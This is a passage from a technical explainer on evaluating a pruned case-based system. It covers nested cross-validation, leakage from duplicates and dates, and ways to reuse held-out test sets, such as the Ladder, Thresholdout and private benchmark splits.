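The saved answers give a second estimate of the standard error. Suppose pruning corrected 24 wrong answers and spoiled 20 right ones. These 44 changes make up 8.8% of the 500 queries, so the standard error of the gain is √(0.088/500), or 1.3 points. This is more than twice the first estimate, and it is safer to use because the first came from only five differences, too few to measure a spread well. If pruning changed answers at the same rate on more queries, the staff would need about 5,500 queries for a gain of 0.8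 points to be twice its standard error.

A difference in accuracy is still easier to measure than an accuracy. The score of 70.8% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on 500 queries. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work that found that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of either.

### How many folds, and how many repeats

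In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive how the choice of splits affects the noise in a cross-validation score. Their formula separates noise due to which cases were sampled from noise due to how they were split. The first depends only on the size of the pool in each round. The second arises when some cases serve as queries more often than others, as happens with repeated random test sets. Ordinary folds use every case equally, so to a first approximation they add no noise of the second kind.

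In O'Connell and Speiser's analysis, the number of folds has little effect on the noise, and leave-one-out has the least noise of any choice under reasonable conditions. Ambroise and McLachlan recommended ten folds because they found leave-one-out highly variable. The two results may not conflict, because O'Connell and Speiser assume that most of the variation comes from individual cases rather than combinations of them. A search that picks a few genes, or deletes one case because it has already deleted another, could easily break that assumption.

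Leave-one-out in the outer loop would require 500 separate pruning searches for a pruned case base, so five or ten folds are more sensible. Repeating the whole procedure with different folds shows how much the result depends on the division. But ten repeats still use the same 500 patients, so they don't reduce the chance error from which patients were sampled, and they shouldn't be counted as 5,000 queries.

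### When nesting may be unnecessary

Gavin Cawley co-wrote the 2010 warning about tuning outside the folds, but later argued that nesting is often not worth the trouble. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested cross-validation with flat cross-validation, in which a single round both tunes the settings and supplies the score. They tested which of 12 learning algorithms each method would choose on 115 two-class datasets.

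The two methods chose the same program 62% of the time, and 71% of the time when only the three best programs were considered. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy between the chosen programs was usually smaller than the error in estimating it. Wainer and Cawley conclude that someone who only wants a good classifier can skip the extra computation. Similarly, Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings barely change when every model is tuned on the test set. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, on predicting the properties of chemicals, also notes that selection bias may be negligible if only a few stable models are compared.

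Wainer and Cawley limit their advice in ways that exclude pruning. The programs they tested each had one to three settings to tune. They are less confident about comparing programs with very different numbers of settings, and they don't recommend the flat method to a scientist who wants to show that one program beats another. In their own rankings, gradient boosting, which had one more setting than its two closest rivals, came first by flat scores but third by nested scores.

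Comparing a pruned case base with the full pool is very unequal, because pruning involves 400 keep-or-delete decisions and using the full pool involves none. The flat method would choose the pruned version almost every time, whether or not pruning helped. It is more defensible for choosing between two pruning methods that search equally extensively, but the winner's score would still need an independent check.

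### A cheaper correction

Nested cross-validation takes more computation than flat cross-validation because it trains more models. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, report that with *K* folds and *C* settings, flat cross-validation trains *KC* + 1 models and nested cross-validation trains *K*²*C* + *K* + 1. For five folds and 20 settings, that is 101 models for flat cross-validation and 506 for nested.

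A nearest-neighbour program has no model to train and can compute all the distances once, so the clinic's climber would finish quickly. But if a system uses a language model to write each answer, a search that scores 1,000 case bases on 400 queries in each of five rounds needs two million answers.

Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no new models. The maker runs flat cross-validation and saves a table with one row per query and one column per setting, recording each setting's answer when that query was held out. The program draws rows at random with replacement until it has as many as the table, finds the setting that does best on them, and scores that setting on the rows it didn't draw, about 37% of the table. After several hundred repeats, the average of these scores estimates how well the winning setting will do on new queries. In their experiments, the correction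 removed the bias about as well as nested cross-validation did. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster variant that draws whole folds instead of single rows, although with ten folds it has only ten units to draw from.

The correction would suit a clinic that wants to compare 30 pruning recipes listed in advance, such as Wilson's editing with different numbers of neighbours. For each recipe, the clinic prunes four folds, uses the remaining cases to answer those in the fifth, and records the answers in one column.

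This correction does not suit a hill climber that uses all 500 queries. It assumes that the columns existed before anyone looked at the rows, but the climber uses the scores so far to decide which case base to try next. Every row, including those that a particular draw leaves out, has therefore already influenced the columns. The correction would remove the luck in choosing among the case bases in the table, but not the luck in how the climber found them. To use it here, the staff would have to run each climb inside the folds and treat the whole climb as one column.

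### Queries that meet themselves

Case-based systems have some hazards of their own, which even correctly nested cross-validation will not remove unless the developer splits the cases carefully.

The simplest test leaves each query in the case base. In *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, a University of Auckland lecture, Watson calls this "leave one in" testing and recommends it as a check on retrieval, because each query should come back as its own best match, but the score does not measure accuracy.

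With one nearest neighbour, the mistake of counting the query as its own neighbour is obvious because the score is close to 100%. With three, it is harder to notice. Suppose there are two classes and each neighbour independently has a 70% chance of carrying the right label. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time. If one of the three is the query itself, only one of the other two has to be right, and the score rises to 91%, which a developer might well believe.

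A system built on a language model can leak a query even after the case is deleted from the case base, if the system stores a lesson that the model wrote after seeing the case or if someone wrote the prompt with that case in mind. In nested cross-validation, the developer therefore has to rebuild the lessons and the prompt in each round from the 400 cases in the pool.

### Near-duplicates and groups

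Many collections contain the same problem more than once, for example because two departments recorded the same patient visit or someone sent a customer complaint again with small changes. If two copies are assigned at random to five folds, they land in different folds about 80% of the time. When they do, the system answers the query from its copy.

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 500 cases form 50 duplicate pairs. About 80 of the 500 outer queries, or 16%, will have their duplicate in the pool. If the system gets all of those right and 70% of the others, it scores 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.70, or about 75%, although its accuracy on new problems is 70%.

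Copies also distort the pruning itself. When leave-one-out removes one copy, the other is still in the case base and supplies the answer. If the search deletes either copy, the remaining one may get a wrong answer when it is tested, which lowers the score. Deleting a useful case that has no copy doesn't carry this penalty, so the search ends up keeping the cases that pruning should remove first.

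The staff should first find all copies of each problem, then either merge them or keep them in the same fold. Any copies that remain should also stay together in the smaller splits inside each round. If real users often repeat old questions, the staff may want to leave some repeats in the test, but they should then report the scores on repeated and new questions separately.

Cases can also be related without being copies, such as five visits by one patient or all the records from one hospital. A random split would measure how well the system handles another visit by a patient already in the data. If the system is meant for new patients, all of a patient's cases belong in one fold, and if it is meant for new hospitals, all of a hospital's cases do. Grouping cases this way usually lowers both scores and may change the gain too, since a case that helps only with its own patient is no longer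 useful. If the 500 cases come from only 20 patients, the standard errors above are far too small, for the same reason that Kaggle's 4,000 brain recordings from seven people made a weak test.

### Dated cases

In many fields the right answer changes over time, as when a hospital adopts a new guideline or a shop changes its refund policy. Cummins (2013) notes in a doctoral thesis on pruning, *Combining and Choosing Case Base Maintenance Algorithms*, that such changes can turn old cases into noise and make the system less accurate. Deleting these cases may be the best reason to prune, but random folds measure the benefit poorly. They let the system answer a query from 2023 with cases from 2025, which it could never do in use, and they give outdated queries as much weight as current ones.

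The alternative is to keep the cases in date order. Suppose the clinic's cases run from 2022 to 2026. In the first round, the staff tune and prune on the cases from 2022 and 2023 and test on those from 2024. In the second, they tune and prune on everything through 2024 and test on 2025, and in the third they test on 2026. Within each round, the climber should also score its deletions on the latest cases in the pool, because otherwise its scores will not favor current answers. The staff test the full pool in the same rounds, so the comparison is still paired.

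This design has fewer test queries, because the earliest cases are never used as queries, and its pool grows from round to round. Its estimate is therefore noisier than one from random folds, but it estimates how the system will do next year, which is what the clinic wants to know.

Watson suggests keeping a fixed reference set of cases and recording the system's performance on it as the case base changes. This is a good way to notice when the system gets worse. But if staff use those scores to decide which cases to delete, the reference set becomes a tuning set.

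### Which case base to deploy

The five outer rounds produce five pruned case bases, each drawn from a different set of 400 cases and probably quite different from each other. For cross-validation in general, Tsamardinos and colleagues advise using none of the models from the rounds, and instead running the same procedure once more on all the data and deploying the result. Here the staff would tune and prune all 500 cases exactly as they did inside each round.

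The 70.8% estimate therefore describes the pruning procedure, not any one case base. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about tumour classifiers, whose cross-validated error describes the method used to build them. The final search on all 500 cases will again produce a score of about 83%, which the staff should ignore.

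Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same kind, and is a poor guide to whether the model in hand is better or worse than that average. Once the inputs are fixed, the estimate and the fitted model's actual error are statistically independent. Their proof doesn't cover case bases, but the same problem probably arises there. One run of a hill climber may delete a valuable case that another run would have kept. That loss won't show in the average over five runs, only in tests of the deployed case base on fresh queries.

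The final case base also draws on 500 cases instead of 400. Most systems improve with more data, so its accuracy should be a little higher than the estimate. Tsamardinos and colleagues mention nearest-neighbour programs as a possible exception.

A gain of 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1 is not good evidence that pruning makes the clinic's system more accurate. If the full pool is fast enough, the staff may as well keep it, since a deleted case might be the only one that resembles some future patient. If looking up cases is slow or expensive, they could reasonably deploy the pruned version, because there is also little evidence that it is worse.

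Whichever system they choose, they should report both outer scores. If the two systems are equally good, reporting only the higher score would overstate performance by about half a point on average.

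## How can a held-out set be used more than once?

A held-out set can be used for several tests if each test reveals little about it. The simple ways to do this are to limit the number of tests, give coarse answers, keep part of the data for a single final score, and replace the set regularly. Two algorithms, the Ladder and the reusable holdout, come with mathematical guarantees, but these need thousands or even millions of queries. Organisers of recent benchmarks mostly rely on private data and regular replacement instead.

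Suppose the clinic has used nested cross-validation to decide whether to prune. A month later someone suggests new feature weights, and then someone else suggests a new prompt, each after seeing how earlier versions did on the same 500 patients. Cross-validation can repeat a program's search inside every fold, but it can't repeat the reasoning that led the staff to these ideas. A fresh test set for every idea would solve this, but each new query needs a confirmed diagnosis.

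### Fewer looks and coarser answers

The easiest step is to log every test, including the ones that produced nothing useful. The staff can then count how many versions they have scored on the test set, which outsiders can't do for a public leaderboard. The staff can also set a limit on the number of tests in advance.

Limiting the number of submissions may protect a held-out set very little on its own, because how much each score reveals matters as much as how many scores are given. In the cancer-screening contest that Whitehill attacked, Kaggle allowed five submissions a day, and Whitehill recovered all 512 test answers with fewer than 100 submissions.

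The union bound shows by how much. Let *N* be the number of different systems that the possible answers could lead the developer to. Solved for the number of queries that keeps every score within ε, the earlier formula becomes

*n* = ln(40*N*)/(2ε²)

The table applies this to ten versions and an error of five points.

| How the maker uses the test set | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 740 |
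| Ten versions, all listed in advance | 1,200 |
| Ten versions in turn, each answer only "pass" or "fail" | 2,100 |
| Ten versions in turn, each answer one of five grades | 3,700 |
| Ten versions in turn, each answer an exact score | 18,400 |
| Ten versions in turn, each on a fresh test set | 12,000 in total |

These are worst-case figures, but they are useful for comparison. Ten exact scores from one set need more queries than ten fresh sets, while ten pass-or-fail answers need about a sixth as many. To get a pass-or-fail answer, the staff have to set the pass mark before the test, such as a two-point gain over the old version, and ask a colleague to run the test and report only whether the new version passed.

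Coarse rounding works the same way. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to hide anything. Blum and Hardt proved that a majority vote of random guesses still inflates the score when the reported scores are within 1/√*n* of the exact ones, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

### A public half and a private half

Kaggle's split into public and private parts is a different kind of protection, because it lets the public score become inflated and takes the final result from the private part. ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve abstract puzzles, uses the same idea. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the puzzles, each entry in the 2025 contest ran offline on 240 unseen tasks. Teams saw their scores on 120 of them immediately, and the organisers withheld the scores on the other 120 until the contest closed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports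 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. Teams therefore received feedback on the first 120 tasks thousands of times, but the winning score of 24% came from the other 120, on which they had received no feedback.

Scoring on the private half keeps the published result from being inflated, but it doesn't help entrants choose what to submit. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one entrant's results on Kaggle. The model with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private part, among the worst of the entrant's models. The model with the best private score, 0.860, was in the middle of the public ranking, so choosing by public score would have ruled it out.

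Small score differences are the least reliable guide to which choice is better. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reviews the decisions behind a single contest entry. The large choices made on public scores held up on the private part of the test set, but the small ones did not. The paper estimates that a change of 0.003 in the public score is in the right direction with a probability of only about 0.6 to 0.7.

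A private set also becomes less reliable if the organisers reuse it in the next contest. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that its organisers acknowledged the risk. An ARC answer is a whole grid, so random guessing reveals far less than it would on a yes-or-no test.

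### Retiring the old set and collecting a new one

A test set that is no longer fit for testing is still good tuning data. Suppose the clinic confirms 100 new diagnoses each quarter. It can use them as queries for one test, then move them to the tuning set and move the oldest tuning patients into the case pool. Every diagnosis stays in use, and every test uses current patients. But a test with 100 queries can detect only a large gain, and confirming a gain of one or two points would take years of quarterly tests.

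*Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes ease.ml/meter, a program that tracks overfitting as a test set is reused. It hides the test set from everyone except the people who write the labels. After each new version, the developers get one of five signals, which show roughly how far the validation score has drifted from the test score. When the program can no longer guarantee that the test set is accurate enough, it calls for a new one of a specified size.

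Other proposals make new questions easier to produce or delay their release. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds private questions from recent research preprints, with expired private sets planned for public release. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes sealing the tasks until every team has frozen its system. This prevents any tuning on the tasks, but teams learn nothing from them until the competition is over.

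### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for a leaderboard that has to stay accurate while people keep submitting. It only shows a new score when there is a clear improvement. They write it in terms of error rates, but in terms of accuracy, with a step size η chosen by the organiser, it works like this:

1. Score the first system on the hidden test set and show the result, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
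2. Score each later system and compare the result with the best score shown so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than η, show it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise show the old best score again.

Suppose a hospital has a hidden test set of 1,000 patients and a step of two points. A maker prunes its case base by hill climbing on a separate tuning set and submits the current version after every 20 deletions.

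| Cases deleted | Score on the hidden set | Must be above | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | – | 70% |
| 20 | 71.3% | 72% | 70% |
| 40 | 72.6% | 72% | 72% |
| 60 | 73.1% | 74% | 72% |
| 80 | 71.9% | 74% | 72% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 74% | 74% |
| 120 | 74.9% | 76% | 74% |
| 140 | 73.5% | 76% | 74% |

The Ladder gave the maker three rounded scores, where an ordinary leaderboard would have given eight exact ones. The maker can't see that the fifth version was worse than the fourth, and so can't learn anything from that drop. But the maker will also never find out whether the version with 120 deletions is really a little better than the one with 100.

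Suppose the maker submits each deletion separately and undoes it unless the displayed score rises. One deletion usually changes one or two answers out of 1,000, which moves the score by far less than two points. The displayed score stays at 70%, so the maker undoes every deletion and ends up with the full case base. This prevents the maker from testing 20 deletions one at a time and combining the ten lucky ones, but it also blocks any real gain that comes in steps that small.

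The guarantee concerns the *leaderboard error*, which is the largest gap at any time between the score shown and the true accuracy of the best system submitted so far. The proof relies on the fact that the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times. Someone who knows when it rose, and to what value, can reconstruct everything the developer saw. There are therefore fairly few possible histories, each history leads to one next system, and the union bound can cover them all. With a well-chosen step, the error after *k* submissions is at most of the order of

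(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas with exact scores the worst-case error grows like √(*k*/*n*). The weakness is the power of one third, which means that halving the error takes eight times as many test queries, compared with four times for a system that the maker fixed in advance.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to about 1/*n*^0.4, so halving the error takes just under six times as many queries. The Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the score it shows. Hardt also proved that no method can beat the one-third power if the scores it shows stay close to the real test scores, as the plain Ladder's do. An attacker who knows the answers to some easy questions can start by getting them wrong on purpose, then correct a few with each submission. This raises the score just enough for the Ladder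 to show a new one every time, and each new score gives the attacker information about the hard questions.

In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. With 10,000 queries that is 3 percentage points, but with 100 queries it is 30, which would make the leaderboard useless.

### Does it work on real submissions?

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset step. It shows a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the new system and the previous best. They used it to replay a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and 3,600 public test photos. The top ten barely changed, with the sixth and eighth entries swapping places on the private ranking and the fifth to seventh changing order on the public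 one.

This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so it can't show much benefit. The evidence of benefit comes from the attack with random guesses, where the ordinary leaderboard's score rose far above 50% and the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from luck.

The protection also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that the required test set size grows roughly as *M*/ε³ for *M* accounts, so guarding against someone with ten accounts takes a test set about ten times as large. A safer variant keeps one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team.

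A more serious problem arises when a leaderboard reports more than one score per submission. A clinic might want separate accuracies for flu, pneumonia and asthma, and a version that sets no record overall may still set one for asthma. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once there are about log *k* criteria, where *k* is the number of submissions, the required size is of the order of √*k*, the same as for a benchmark that has to give an accurate score for every submission.

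Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attack submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined them by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the 90th-percentile gap between scores on the reused questions and held-out ones, averaged over the benchmarks, was 4.1 points. In 49% of trials the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. When the leaderboard instead showed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the gap was 8.4 points and these false wins occurred in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether developers who aren't attacking the leaderboard would run into this problem.

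### The reusable holdout

The second algorithm is for a developer working alone with two sets of data, one of them open and the other locked away. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call it Thresholdout. Their open set is the training data, but the proof allows any first estimate, so the maker of a case base could use the tuning score. The organiser picks a threshold *T* and a budget *B*, which is the number of times the developer may be caught overfitting. For each version:

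1. The program computes its score on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds a little random noise to *T*. If the two scores differ by less than that, it returns the tuning score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If the clinic submits its hill-climbed case base, which scores 83% on the tuning set and 71% on the held-out set, the program returns about 71% and deducts from the budget. If the clinic submits a lightly edited case base that scores 71% on the tuning set and 70% on the held-out set, the program returns the tuning score of 71% and leaves the budget unchanged. In the second case, the staff learn only that the tuning score was roughly right.

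The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. With this noise, changing one held-out patient's data hardly changes the probability of any answer the program might give. A developer who sees only these answers can't learn much about individual patients, and so can't easily overfit the held-out set by fitting them.

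With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The required size of the held-out set grows with the logarithm of the number of versions tested, so a developer can test a very large number of versions, provided that few overfit.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data in which no feature predicted the label. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin flip, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was strong enough in both halves. The analyst then combined the 500 that looked best on the training half into a classifier by voting. Any such classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half because the analyst had used that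 half to check each feature. A maker who keeps only the deletions that help on both the tuning set and the test set, then reports the test score, makes the same mistake.

With Thresholdout and a threshold of four points, the held-out score itself showed essentially no overfitting, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. When the researchers gave 20 of the features a weak real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. They repeated the experiment 100 times, but with only one kind of data and one kind of analyst.

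With an error of four points, you can tell that a score of 83% is badly inflated, but not whether pruning gained 0.8 points or nothing.

### How many queries the guarantees need

Suppose an organiser uses the Ladder and wants the leaderboard error to stay under ten points over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence. The organiser would need about 34,000 test queries by the counting in Blum and Hardt's proof, even with the best step size, or about 8,000 by a tighter count of the possible histories. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the tighter count still allows an error of more than 50 points.

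The constants in the proof for Thresholdout are much worse. For 100 versions and a tolerance of ten points, the formula gives about 14 million held-out queries with a budget of ten and 1.4 million with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings required by the proof are not intended for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones.

A small benchmark can give an imprecise score even without reuse, since the bound on the error for one fixed system on 100 tasks is already 13.6 points. The maker of a small case base can still ignore improvements smaller than one standard error, which is a sensible habit but doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

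This is probably one reason the algorithms have not caught on. Whitehill wrote in the 2018 version of the paper on the log-loss attack that he knew of no competition that used the Ladder or anything like it. The recent testing policies of ARC Prize and of the retrieval benchmark RTEB mention neither algorithm.

### Private test sets in 2025 and 2026

Organisers instead keep some questions secret and compare models' scores on the secret and public questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 Thai legal questions, has a secret test split for the leaderboard, a published validation split, and a reserve. The test and validation splits were drawn to be similar, and the scores of 13 models differ by at most 0.16 points between them. If a later model scores several points higher on the published questions than on the secret ones, it has probably trained on the published questions or been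 tuned to them.

The ARC Prize Foundation also tests commercial models outside its annual contest, under rules published in *ARC Prize Verified*. Models from large providers get a single run on a "semi-private" set, costing no more than $10,000. The foundation says that providers should not expect repeated feedback for improving a model. Because the tasks pass through the providers' servers, it requires them to keep no data. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year in case some data leaks anyway.

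ARC Prize accepts an outside submission only if its public and semi-private scores agree to within 10 points on the first version of the benchmark, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The limits are loose because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones on the first version and harder on the third, so honest systems show a gap too. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists one entry that scored 62.8% on the 400 public tasks and 47.5% on the 100 semi-private ones. Under the report's ten-point rule, that gap is overfitting, although a difference between samples of this size has a standard error of over five points from chance alone.

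Sometimes public and private results differ in something other than the score. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, posted on the forum of a 2026 contest about estimating the behaviour of small neural networks, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This suggests that the entry treated the public networks specially. The organisers replied that they score entries on 50 public and 50 private networks and use the private ones to monitor the difference.

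For case-based systems, the most relevant attempt at a reusable held-out set is RTEB, a benchmark for the embedding models used to choose which texts, or cases, a system retrieves. According to *Introducing RTEB* (2025), it launched in October 2025 with 20 open datasets and 13 closed ones. Only the maintainers of MTEB can run models on the closed datasets, and they promised not to publish models trained on them. Some models scored notably lower on the closed datasets than on the open ones, which the launch post treats as a sign of overfitting.

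The design has two weaknesses. Several closed sets come from public sources, such as a well-known collection of finance questions and a Japanese government website, so a model may have been trained on the text even if nobody has tuned on the test. The closed sets also differ from the open ones in language and subject, which may explain part of any drop in score. One reader commented that English-only models tended to do worse on the closed data, and that this could reflect the mix of languages. Matched splits like those of *NitiBench+* avoid this second problem.

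Private data also takes a lot of work to maintain. Stephantul's blog post *Evaluating static models on RTEB* points out that developers can hill-climb on MTEB's open datasets without training on them. RTEB's closed datasets prevent this, but someone has to run every new model on them by hand. MTEB has since removed the private average from RTEB's table and the private tasks from its ranking. At the end of November 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still described the removal as temporary. Until the private scores return, the ranking depends only on datasets that anyone can download and tune on.
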